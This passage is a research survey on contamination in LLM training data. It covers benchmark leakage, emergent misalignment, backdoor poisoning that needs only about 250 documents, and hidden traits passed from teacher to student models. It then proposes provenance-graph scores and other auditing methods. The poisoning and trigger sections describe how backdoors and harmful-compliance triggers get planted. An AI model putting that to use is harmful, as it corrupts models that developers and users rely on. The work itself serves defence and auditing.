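In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on web text to which they had added questions from seven benchmarks. Some questions appeared four times and others up to 144 times. The researchers then compared the models' accuracy on these questions with their accuracy on 10,000 questions left out of the training text.

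A common rule of thumb is to train a model on about 20 tokens per parameter. When a model with 774 million parameters trained on that much text, including four copies of a test question raised accuracy from 49% to 65%. More clean text weakened the effect. For a model with 124 million parameters, 12 copies raised accuracy by 18 percentage points when it trained on twice the rule-of-thumb amount of text, but the gain was too small to detect at fifteen times the rule-of-thumb amount.

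Training on clean text after a leak also makes a model forget the leaked data. Bordt and colleagues trained a partly trained version of OLMo-7B, an earlier Olmo model, on benchmark questions four times, which raised its accuracy by 17 points on average. They then continued with clean text for 13% of the remaining training, and 87% of the gain disappeared. Forgetting may not always be complete, though. In a similar experiment, *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) still found a statistically significant effect for questions repeated 144 times, even after clean training on five times the usual amount of text.

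In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) studied problems that require a model to write out a solution. They trained models of up to 344 million parameters on text containing 0 to 3,162 copies of the test questions from MATH. With ten copies or fewer, the models scored about as badly as uncontaminated ones, but at around 100 copies the scores jumped. Adding fresh text weakened this effect too. Further training on MATH's separate training questions also made heavily contaminated models worse at predicting the test solutions, because they forgot some of what they had memorised.

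These results suggest that deduplication helps somewhat, even though it leaves benchmark coverage unchanged. A model learns much less from a question that occurs once than from one that occurs a hundred times. But developers often train on a fine-tuning dataset several times, so the model sees even a single copy repeatedly. Fine-tuning also comes late in training, so there may be little clean text afterwards to make the model forget the question.

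Larger models may also forget less. When Bordt and colleagues trained models of different sizes on the same 7 billion tokens, including four copies of a question raised the smallest model's score by 5 points and that of the largest, which had 1.6 billion parameters, by 20.

### Wrong and harmful answers

Fine-tuning a model on bad answers in one field can make it give harmful answers in others, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) mixed correct and deliberately bad examples in fine-tuning sets of 6,000. The wider misbehaviour appeared when somewhere between 25% and 75% of the examples were bad. *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (2025) reports a dramatic drop in technical performance and safety when only 10% of the training data was incorrect.

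The share of bad answers matters when the size of the dataset is fixed. But 25% of 6,000 examples is 1,500, and the experiment doesn't show whether 1,500 bad examples among 60,000 would do less harm. To separate the effect of the share from the effect of the number, an experiment would have to hold the number of bad examples constant and vary only the number of clean ones.

A behaviour test can also miss the early stages of misalignment. In *Persona Features*, models trained on data that was 5% bad still scored 0% on the misalignment tests, but an internal feature linked to misbehaviour was already active. Further training on clean data did reduce misalignment quickly, however. After 35 training steps on correct health advice, only 0.5% of a misaligned model's answers were still misaligned.

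### A near-constant number of poisoned documents

A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a particular trigger. Earlier studies assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data. Large models seemed fairly safe on that assumption, because even 0.1% of a huge corpus is more text than most attackers could plant.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption directly in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The researchers, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and used proportionally more text for larger models. Each model's training data included 100, 250 or 500 documents meant to make it produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

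Poisoning the training data with 100 documents failed, but 250 were enough at every model size. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. Under the haircut rule, which scales risk by the tainted share of the data, the largest model should have been about 22 times safer than the smallest.

Fine-tuning gave the same pattern. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. For a given number of poisoned examples, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed how often the trigger worked.

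The figure of 250 documents applies to one simple behaviour in models much smaller than today's largest. More complicated behaviours might need more. Further training on clean data slowly weakened another backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German. In the researchers' tests, the backdoors planted in pretraining did not survive later fine-tuning.

Clean text erased leaked questions but not backdoors, probably partly because the experiments used different amounts of it. For a given model size, Souly and colleagues used at most twice the usual amount of pretraining text, while Bordt and colleagues used up to fifteen times the usual amount. The 250 documents also all taught the same behaviour, whereas a model had to memorise each leaked question from only a few copies. And ordinary text hardly ever contains the trigger, so training on it does little to make a model unlearn the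 response.

If harm depends on the number of poisoned rows rather than their share, the haircut rule can rank two datasets in the wrong order. Suppose a source has a million rows, 500 of them poisoned. One maker combines the whole source with 9 million clean rows. The poisoned share falls from 0.05% to 0.005%, but all 500 poisoned rows remain. Another maker takes a random tenth of the source and adds nothing. The share stays at about 0.05%, but only about 50 poisoned rows remain. The haircut rule makes the first dataset look ten times safer than the second. But if the backdoor needed between 100 and 250 examples, as in the pretraining experiments, only the first dataset would have enough to plant it.

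### When clean data strengthens the effect

In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that clean data can even make poisoned data more effective. They instructed a small open model, Qwen3-8B, to answer only in German, then had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The same model without the instruction wrote lists for users with other names or no name. None of the lists contained German.

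A student trained on 5,000 of Michael's lists never answered in German. A student trained on the same 5,000 lists plus 100,000 clean ones answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others. A student trained on the 5,000 lists alone for as many steps still never used German, so longer training doesn't explain the difference.

With the total fixed at 30,000 lists, the results followed a curve that no proportional score could fit. The German rate was zero when all the lists were clean, peaked at 58.7% when 30% came from the German-speaking teacher, and fell back to zero when all of them did.

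Clarke and colleagues suggest an explanation. Michael's name and the number task always occur together in the poisoned lists, so the student could associate German with either. It tends to associate German with the task, which is more prominent but absent from ordinary conversation. The clean lists contain the same task without the German influence, which makes the name the better explanation for the German.

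They also describe this with a simple regression model. The fraction of the teacher's trait that the student shows when the trigger is present is

L = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + qn))

where p is the number of poisoned examples and n the number of clean ones. The value q runs from 0, for clean data unrelated to the poisoned task, to 1, for the same task. The constants a and c set how strongly training resists associating the trait with the task and with the trigger.

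The researchers illustrate the formula with a = 50 and c = 1,500. With these values, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give L ≈ 0.03. Adding 100,000 clean examples of the same task raises L to about 0.76, while adding 100,000 unrelated examples leaves it at 0.03. With only 100 poisoned examples, L can't exceed about 0.06 however much clean data there is. The formula reproduces the general shape of the results, but it doesn't explain why one model learned the trait from a very large number of poisoned examples with no clean data.

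The effect also occurred with harmful behaviour, though more weakly. One student trained on examples of cheating at a task, each with an instruction to cheat. With that instruction, 6.7% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. When clean examples with an ordinary instruction replaced 80% of the training data, the rate rose to 15.7%.

Clarke and colleagues built their data to study this effect, and nearly all of their experiments used two small language models, so the effect may be rare in practice. Still, makers of fine-tuning datasets routinely combine similar data from different sources, and a source may have its own template or stock phrase that could act as a trigger. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing these features before mixing the data but haven't tested this.

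They also warn that when several specialised teachers each cover one subject, the subject could become the trigger. The Olmo developers split the work between two teachers in roughly this way. If one teacher had an unwanted trait, the student might show it only in that teacher's subjects, and tests on other subjects would miss it.

### Hidden traits in mixed data

In other experiments, mixing in clean data weakened subliminal learning. Clarke and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Schrodi and colleagues in which a trait almost stopped passing to the student once a quarter of the data came from a teacher without the trait. The German result may be consistent with this, because clean data seems to strengthen a trait only if something distinguishes the poisoned prompts from the clean ones. When Clarke and colleagues removed the names from all the prompts, the German answers disappeared.

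Dilution can also remove the benefit the data was meant to provide. Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026), in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, trained a student on data from a teacher that was better at mathematics but had a hidden favourite animal. They replaced up to 20% of the teacher's data with text from the student's original model. As they replaced more of the data, the student picked up less of the preference but also learned less mathematics.

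Using fewer distinct examples worked better. A student trained sixteen times on the same 1,000 examples named the teacher's animal in 2% of its answers, compared with 34% for a student trained once on 16,000 examples. Both students had the same amount of training and did equally well at mathematics. A count of tainted rows should therefore distinguish new rows from repeats.

Pooling data from several sources may not be enough by itself to make tainted data harmless. In *Defense via Consensus*, Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026) combined data from two teachers, one with a hidden preference for pandas and the other for eagles. Their method fine-tunes a separate model on each source, then generates new answers from what the models agree on. A student trained on the pooled data kept more of these preferences than one trained with this method.

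In another test, five of six sources contained bad medical advice. A model trained on all six together gave bad advice in 28 of 320 answers, compared with 3 for the original model. Combining the six separate models under the researchers' stricter agreement rule reduced the number of bad answers to 5.

That method works only if the developer knows which rows came from which source and the sources are reasonably independent. A provenance graph could help check both conditions. For example, if two of the six sources descended from the same dataset, their agreement would be weaker evidence than it appeared.

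All these experiments mixed data for a single round of training. In Vo and colleagues' ten-generation chains, each model learned only from numbers its predecessor generated. Nobody appears to have measured whether a hidden trait survives when dataset makers add data from other sources at every step, which is how most real datasets develop.

### Count, share or presence

The table sorts the kinds of taint by what the harm seems to depend on.

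| Kind of taint | What the harm depends on | Effect of adding clean data |
|---|---|---|
| Illegal material | Its presence | None |
| Backdoor | Mainly the number of poisoned examples | Small in the amounts tested |
| Leaked test questions | The number of different questions and the copies of each | Weakens the effect, especially if the model trains on it afterwards |
| Wrong or harmful answers | Their share, in datasets of a fixed size | Probably weakens the effect |
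| Hidden traits | The number of different examples and what accompanies them | Can weaken or strengthen the effect |

Random sampling offers little protection against illegal material. If a source contains m illegal images and a dataset maker takes a random fraction f of the source, the chance that the sample includes at least one of them is about 1 − (1 − f)^m. With 50 illegal images and a 10% sample, that chance is 99.5%. Even a 1% sample has about a 39% chance of including one.

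A contamination score should therefore include the number of tainted rows as well as their share of the dataset, because the share alone doesn't give the count. A share of 0.1% could mean 5 rows in a dataset of 5,000 or 5,000 rows in a dataset of 5 million, and only the second would contain enough poisoned examples to plant a backdoor like the one Souly and colleagues tested.

Counts are also easy to update along a provenance graph. Adding clean rows leaves the number of tainted rows unchanged, while sampling a random tenth of a dataset reduces that number to about a tenth. For leaked questions, the record should list the number of different questions separately from the number of rows they occupy, because deduplication reduces only the number of rows. Li and colleagues already publish the number of different questions for each contaminated dataset, but not the number of rows.

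## How should a contamination score for datasets be computed and used?

The evidence from real lineages suggests how to build a contamination score, but such a score is a construction, not an established method.

Each dataset needs a separate score for every flagged source and every kind of taint. Different kinds of taint also call for different units.

| Kind of taint | What the score estimates | Costly check for high-scoring datasets |
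|---|---|---|
| Leaked test questions | Number of different questions, and of the rows they occupy | Search by meaning |
| Poisoned examples | Number of different poisoned rows | Inspect rows from the flagged source and test for backdoors |
| Illegal material | Chance that at least one item is present | Search for every known item |
| A teacher's hidden trait | Number of different rows the teacher wrote or selected | Test the teacher |

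For hidden traits, the number of rows measures only how much the teacher contributed, not how much of the trait a particular student would pick up.

Huang and colleagues already publish a contamination score based on text matches, not derivation. The score is 1 − L/N, where N is the number of samples in a dataset and L is the number that match a benchmark. Like corpus share, it makes large datasets look clean. Caco-1.3M, for example, would score about 0.9987 out of 1 for its Omni-MATH questions. Counting the distinct benchmark questions in a dataset avoids this problem.

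The basic calculation estimates the number of tainted items a dataset inherits by multiplying the number in its parent by the carry-over rate of the edge. If a parent contains 1,000 leaked questions and the edge passes on 30% of them, the new dataset should contain about 300. When someone searches a dataset and counts its leaked questions, that count replaces the estimate and is used to calculate the estimates for its descendants.

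### Any path, strongest path or number of paths

Scoring a dataset with several routes to the flagged source requires a rule for combining them. Database researchers have worked on a similar problem, because a row in a query result can also come from several combinations of source rows.

*Provenance Semirings* (Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen, 2007) showed that one kind of arithmetic covers many such rules. Every source row gets a tag. When a query needs two rows together, it multiplies their tags, and when either of two routes would produce the same result, it adds the routes' tags. "Multiply" and "add" can be any two operations that form a commutative semiring, which means that order and grouping don't matter for either operation, multiplication distributes over addition, and there are a 0 and a 1 that behave as usual. *Provenance for Regular Path Queries* (Grahne and Thomo, 2020) applied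 the idea to paths in graphs.

On a provenance graph, the tags go on the edges. Call the edge from Omni-MATH to DeepScaleR a, and the edge from there to Caco-1.3M b. Call the two edges of the route through Big-Math c and d. The provenance of Caco-1.3M is then

ab + cd

and different choices of arithmetic answer different questions about it.

| Question | Tag on each edge | "Multiply" along a path | "Add" across paths | Answer for Caco-1.3M |
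|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is there any path? | true | and | or | true |
| How many paths are there? | 1 | × | + | 2 |
| How long is the shortest path? | 1 | + | take the smaller | 2 |
| How strong is the strongest path? | 0.5 | × | take the larger | 0.25 |
| Which questions could have arrived? | the set of questions the edge lets through | keep what the sets share | merge the sets | a list of questions |

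"Any path" is the poison rule from cryptocurrency tracing, and "strongest path" is the maximum rule with a decay factor of 0.5. A plain average of the parents' scores doesn't fit because the result depends on how the parents are grouped, but a weighted average fits if each edge's tag is the share of the new dataset's rows from that parent.

The expression has to be worked out only once, because Green and colleagues prove that substituting tags into the finished expression gives the same answer as using those tags from the beginning. In one of their examples, a result has the provenance 2r² + rs. If the database holds five copies of row r and one of row s, the result occurs 2 × 5² + 5 × 1 = 55 times.

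The expression also contains more information than a list of ancestors. In the same example, two results both depend on rows r and s, but one can be produced from r alone and the other from s alone. Someone who stopped trusting r would need to know which result could be produced without it. Green and colleagues say in their slides that this kind of trust decision, in a system for sharing data between databases, was one of their reasons for the work. For Caco-1.3M, an auditor who found that DeepScaleR had passed on nothing would set b to 0, leaving cd, so the dataset would still have a route to Omni-MATH through Big-Math.

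A single pass through the graph is enough because of the distributive law. SYNTHETIC-2 has two routes to Omni-MATH, and both end with the edge from Skywork-OR1. If that edge is g, and the two routes to Skywork-OR1 are e and af, then eg + afg = (e + af)g, so the computer can score Skywork-OR1 once and pass on the result. Software that does this arithmetic already exists for databases. *ProvSQL* (2025) describes a system that tracks both the provenance of query results and their probabilities.

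### Counting each question once

Adding counts of leaked questions across paths can count the same question twice. DeepScaleR contains 3,502 Omni-MATH questions and Big-Math contains 2,554, with at least 1,650 in both. If Caco-1.3M had copied both datasets in full, adding the counts from the two paths would give a total larger than the number of questions in Omni-MATH.

The set arithmetic in the last row of the table avoids the error, because merging two sets keeps only one copy of anything they share. Using it would mean numbering the benchmark's questions from 1 to 4,406 and recording which ones each dataset contains. At one bit per question, the record takes 551 bytes per dataset, or about 240 kilobytes for all 430 datasets in Li and colleagues' graph. These records are easy to store, but somebody has to find the questions in each dataset or persuade its maker to keep the labels.

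When only the counts are available, the score can carry a lower and an upper bound:

low(v) = the largest value of r(u, v) × low(u) over all parents u

high(v) = the smaller of B and the sum of r(u, v) × high(u) over all parents u

Here r(u, v) is the carry-over rate of the edge from u to v, and B is the number of questions in the benchmark. The lower bound assumes the largest contribution includes all the others. The upper bound assumes the contributions don't overlap, unless they add up to more than the whole benchmark.

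Caco-1.3M can serve as a test. The edge from Big-Math to another dataset, AM-Thinking, had a measured carry-over rate of 0.50. Suppose an auditor who hadn't yet searched Caco-1.3M used that rate for both of Caco-1.3M's edges.

| Assumption | Estimated Omni-MATH questions in Caco-1.3M |
|---|---|
| The routes share no questions (upper bound) | 3,028 |
| The maker sampled half of each parent separately | 2,390 to 2,616 |
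| The maker merged the parents, removed repeats and kept half | 1,751 to 2,203 |
| The strongest route includes everything (lower bound) | 1,751 |
| Measured by exact matching | 1,672 |

The middle rows give ranges because the overlap is known only to be between 1,650 and 2,554 questions. Adding the routes overestimates the leak by 81%, while using the strongest route alone overestimates it by 5%. The measured count is below the lower bound because the assumed rate was too high. DeepScaleR could have passed on at most 1,672 of its 3,502 questions, a rate of 0.48.

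The good result for the strongest route was partly luck. The same rate of 0.5 predicts that 2,133 of the 4,265 questions in Skywork-OR1 reached SYNTHETIC-2, but Li and colleagues found only 1,014. The rate was too high for that edge. The overlap did not cause the error, because both routes run through Skywork-OR1 and a search had already counted its questions.

A similar choice between counting items and tracking shares arises in other data systems. *Toward Temporal Attribution Analytics in Dataflows* (Kosyfaki, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes discrete data from "liquid" data. Leaked questions are discrete, while corpus share behaves more like a liquid because it mixes.

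### Estimating carry-over rates

An auditor can estimate an edge's carry-over rate by randomly sampling tainted items from the parent and searching for them in the new dataset. If the search finds 5 of 20 sampled questions, the rate is probably between 0.1 and 0.5. With 25 of 100, the range narrows to about 0.18 to 0.34. The search should also look for reworded questions.

Sampling reduces the number of comparisons a language-model judge has to make, but not the computation needed to embed the new dataset, so a large graph will still have many unaudited edges. These need to be assigned a rate from similar audited edges.

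The kind of derivation is an obvious guide to the rate. Distillation, for example, should have a high rate for test questions and a low one for the old teacher's habits. Li and colleagues store the kind of derivation with each edge and mention contamination tracking as one use for it. But their published list of contaminated paths doesn't include these labels, so it can't be used to get a separate rate for each kind.

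The measured rates also vary too much to give a useful general figure. Six later edges have usable rates for test questions, ranging from 0.13 to 0.88, with an average of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.28. Numbers drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1 would have a standard deviation of 0.29, so these six rates barely help predict a seventh. Searching for even 20 questions on an edge gives a better estimate of its rate than averaging the rates of the others.

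A simple way to express this uncertainty is to give the range of the audited rates. If the next edge comes from the same population as n audited ones, its rate falls between their lowest and highest with probability

(n − 1) / (n + 1)

For six edges, that is 5/7, or 71%. An auditor would need 19 edges for 90% and 39 for 95%. Ideally, each kind of derivation would have that many.

The ranges widen quickly over several hops. If a dataset contains 1,000 leaked questions and two unaudited edges follow, each with a rate between 0.13 and 0.88, between 17 and about 770 questions would remain. A score of "about 250" would hide that uncertainty, so the published figure should include the range. It should also include the "unknown" label for datasets with undocumented parents, because the range covers only recorded edges.

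The six rates are probably too high on average, because they all come from datasets in which Li and colleagues found matches, which leaves out edges that passed on nothing. Three of the six are also for edges that end at AM-Thinking, whose makers may have filtered all their sources in the same way. A fair test would estimate rates from some families of datasets and check the predictions on others. If the score gives 90% ranges, about 90% of the measured counts should fall inside them.

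### Ranking datasets for inspection

With ranges this wide, the score is a poor reason to delete a dataset. Deleting Caco-1.3M for its Omni-MATH questions would discard about 1.3 million rows to remove 1,672. The score is better used to decide where to spend money on a proper search. Li and colleagues similarly recommend checking a dataset's ancestors before adding it to a training set.

Recall at a fixed budget of k inspections measures how well a ranking helps an auditor find contaminated datasets. It is the fraction of all contaminated datasets that are among the first k the auditor inspects. A false alarm is an inspected dataset that turns out to be clean.

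Li and colleagues list 11 datasets downstream of TheoremQA and report matches in six. Suppose the other five are clean and an auditor inspects the nearest datasets first.

| Datasets inspected | Contaminated datasets found | False alarms | Recall | Recall in random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (up to two hops) | 4 | 0 | 67% | 36% |
| 7 (up to three hops) | 5 | 2 | 83% | 64% |
| 10 (up to four hops) | 6 | 4 | 100% | 91% |

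Distance helps most when the budget is small. The last contaminated dataset, OmniThought-0528, is four hops away and takes much longer to find.

Ranking datasets by estimated counts isn't always better than ranking them by distance. Suppose the auditor knows the number of TheoremQA questions in every dataset within two hops, applies a rate of 0.5 to each later edge, and uses the strongest route for each dataset. OmniThought-0528 then gets an estimate of 31 questions and ranks last of the 11 datasets. Because it is one of the six contaminated datasets, finding all six would take 11 inspections, one more than when ranking by distance.

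A single edge causes much of the error in the ranking. The calculation assumes that half of the TheoremQA questions in WebInstructSub reached DeepMath-103K, but the dataset's documentation suggests that its makers used a different part of WebInstructSub, so a rate near zero is more realistic. With that correction, DeepMath-103K and its descendant ScaleDiff-Math drop to the bottom, and OmniThought-0528 rises to ninth place with an estimate of 18 questions. The auditor now finds all six contaminated datasets in nine inspections, with three false alarms. This is one small example, and the correction was easy to choose with the answers already known. Still, it suggests that reading the documentation for an important edge can help more than improving the formula.

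OmniThought, one of those false alarms, may be contaminated, although Li and colleagues report no matches for it. OmniThought-0528 contains 35 TheoremQA questions, and both of its recorded routes run through OmniThought. Unless the graph is missing an edge or the questions were reworded along the way, OmniThought should contain at least those 35.

The calculation also leaves out contaminated datasets with no recorded path from TheoremQA, which a graph-based ranking can't find. Two such datasets would lower recall after seven inspections from 5/6 to 5/8. To measure how many are missed, an auditor has to reserve part of the budget for datasets chosen at random from outside the flagged lineage.

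Larger datasets also take more effort to search. Caco-1.3M is about 1,600 times the size of LIMO, so an auditor might as well search LIMO whatever its score and use the ranking only for large datasets. A sensible ranking would order datasets by the expected number of contaminated items divided by the effort needed to search them.

For hidden traits, ranking teacher models makes more sense than ranking datasets. If one teacher generated the answers in 12 datasets, a single set of behaviour tests on that teacher is informative about all 12. The auditor could start with the teachers that generated the most rows in the planned training mix, giving priority to those that share a base model with the planned student. A teacher that passes could still be harmful, since the tests might not cover the trait that matters.

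### Grouping data by origin

Researchers used provenance to find bad training data before today's language models existed. In 2017, Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues proposed grouping training examples by origin, such as the sensor or user account that supplied them, in *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models*. For each group, their method trains one model with the group and one without it, and removes the group if the second model does better on trusted test data.

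When no trusted test data exists, they split all the data into training and evaluation parts and leave the suspect group out of both. In their small simulation, removing the poisoned points from the training data alone lowered measured accuracy from 82% to 78%, because those left in the evaluation data now counted as errors. Removing them from both parts raised accuracy to 93%.

Judging examples as a group makes weak effects easier to see than judging them one at a time, and requires fewer rounds of training. But the method assumes that an attacker wants to reduce the model's overall accuracy. A backdoor may leave accuracy unchanged until the trigger appears, and leaked test questions can raise accuracy. If the evaluation used the leaked benchmark, this method would favour the contaminated group. Training a large language model once for every source would also be very expensive, so a provenance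 score might help choose a few sources to test this way.

### Watermarks and canary strings

A dataset's owner can also mark the data in advance. A text watermark is a slight statistical bias in the choice of words, which readers don't notice but a detector with the right key can measure. *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection* (2026) describes the aim as letting an auditor tell from a trained model that its developer used the dataset. Ideally, the auditor needs only the model's answers, not its internal probabilities.

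A model trained on watermarked text tends to reproduce some of the watermark's bias, an effect called radioactivity. *Leave No TRACE* (2025) calls this an unintended side effect of watermarks originally meant to identify a model's output. *Waterfall* (2024) watermarked abstracts of scientific papers, 4,000 for each topic, and fine-tuned a version of GPT-2 on them. With 100 queries to the fine-tuned model, its test perfectly separated watermarked sources from others.

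*Source Attribution for Large Language Model-Generated Data* (2023) used a harder test, with 20 categories of papers, only 10 of which the model had trained on. The method consistently recognised the categories left out of training. For the other 10, it identified the right source 74.84% of the time and ranked it in the top three 95.76% of the time.

A watermark doesn't depend on documentation, so a dataset maker can't defeat it just by failing to list a source. But it has to be added before release, so it's too late for the copies of Omni-MATH already in circulation. To replace a provenance graph, a watermark would also have to survive selection, rewording and mixing each time one dataset is derived from another, but these experiments covered only training directly on the marked text.

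False matches also become a concern when there are many watermark keys. *LLM Watermarking as Big Data Provenance* (2026) notes that researchers have paid less attention to false positives at scale and to telling many keys apart than to detecting single samples. If each of 430 datasets had its own watermark and each test had a 1% false positive rate, a model trained on none of them would produce about four false matches on average.

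A simpler method is the canary string, a unique, meaningless string that a benchmark's makers put in its files so that developers can search their training data for it and leave those files out. A model that can complete the string has probably seen one of the files. But dataset makers often copy only the questions and answers, without the string. tianpan.co's blog post *The Watermark Your Eval Set Still Needed* (2026), which recommends marking even private test sets, points out that public benchmarks became contaminated despite such precautions.

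If the data carries no mark, an auditor can try membership inference, which uses a model's behaviour to guess whether a particular text was in its training data. *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) describes the results for language models as weak and confounded. Another test checks whether a model assigns higher probability to a benchmark's questions in their published order than in other orders, but *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection* notes that this fails if the developer shuffled the data before training.

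### Attributing behaviour to a source

Attribution works in the other direction, starting from something a model did and looking for the data responsible. *DEBUGLM* (Mo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave each training dataset a tag and trained models to add the source dataset's tag to an answer whenever a special marker appeared in the prompt. With five datasets, two 8-billion-parameter models added the correct tag about 96% of the time.

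A separate small classifier that read the finished answers did slightly better, at about 98%. When the researchers changed the questions to require single-letter answers, methods that relied on the wording of answers failed badly, but the trained-in tags still worked.

The five datasets covered very different material, including medical conversations, invented authors and hazardous knowledge. DeepScaleR and Big-Math would be much harder to tell apart, because the Omni-MATH questions they share have no single correct source. The tag also identifies only the dataset the developer used, but a provenance graph could then list that dataset's own sources.

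Two benchmarks now compare such methods. *DATE-LM* tests how well attribution methods select training data, filter toxic or biased examples and trace facts. *Watershed* (2026) covers provenance methods, such as watermarks and membership inference, from data preparation to auditing a finished model. It confirms that their effectiveness varies by stage and task, so no single technique is an obvious replacement for the rest. A lineage score should be tested in the same way.

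### When matching the items is enough

The main objection to this approach is that matching items directly makes the graph unnecessary. Huang and colleagues traced nearly all of their 1.45 million problems by text and meaning, and found tens of thousands of leaks without estimating any carry-over rates. A search also gives an actual count rather than the wide range the graph gives.

The objection is mostly right for leaked questions from a known benchmark, because fine-tuning datasets are small compared with pretraining text and a large developer could search every one it uses. The graph would then save some computing time and help explain where a leak came from, but it wouldn't change which questions the developer removed. A ranking would help smaller teams more.

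Matching doesn't help when contamination leaves no trace in the text, as with the owl-loving teacher's lists of numbers. The record of which model wrote the data may then be the only practical clue to its source. That record can also be useful years later, if someone discovers a fault in a widely used teacher.

A record of teachers would also help an auditor use the method of Egan and colleagues for finding unknown traits. If Δ₁ to Δₘ are the weight changes from fine-tuning a base model separately on m datasets from one teacher, the estimated direction of the trait is proportional to

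S⁻¹ Δ̄

where Δ̄ is the average change and S is a table of how much the changes differ from one another in each direction. Multiplying by the inverse of S reduces the directions in which the datasets disagree, such as the skills that each one teaches. What remains is a change that all the datasets produced consistently, as a hidden trait should.

The auditor then pushes the model much further in that direction and reads its answers. In the researchers' tests with animal preferences, the model began to mention the animal when answering unrelated questions. Egan and colleagues present the method as a screening procedure because the calculation always produces some direction, even when there is no trait. If pushing the model further in that direction doesn't change its behaviour, it probably has no trait that the method can find.

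Li and colleagues' graph has no nodes for teachers, so it can't yet supply the groups of datasets that this requires. The datasets' names sometimes help. Raiden-DeepSeek-R1 and R1-Distill-SFT, for example, appear to share a teacher. It would make sense to run the test on the base model the developer plans to train, since a trait that doesn't pass to that model poses little danger to it.
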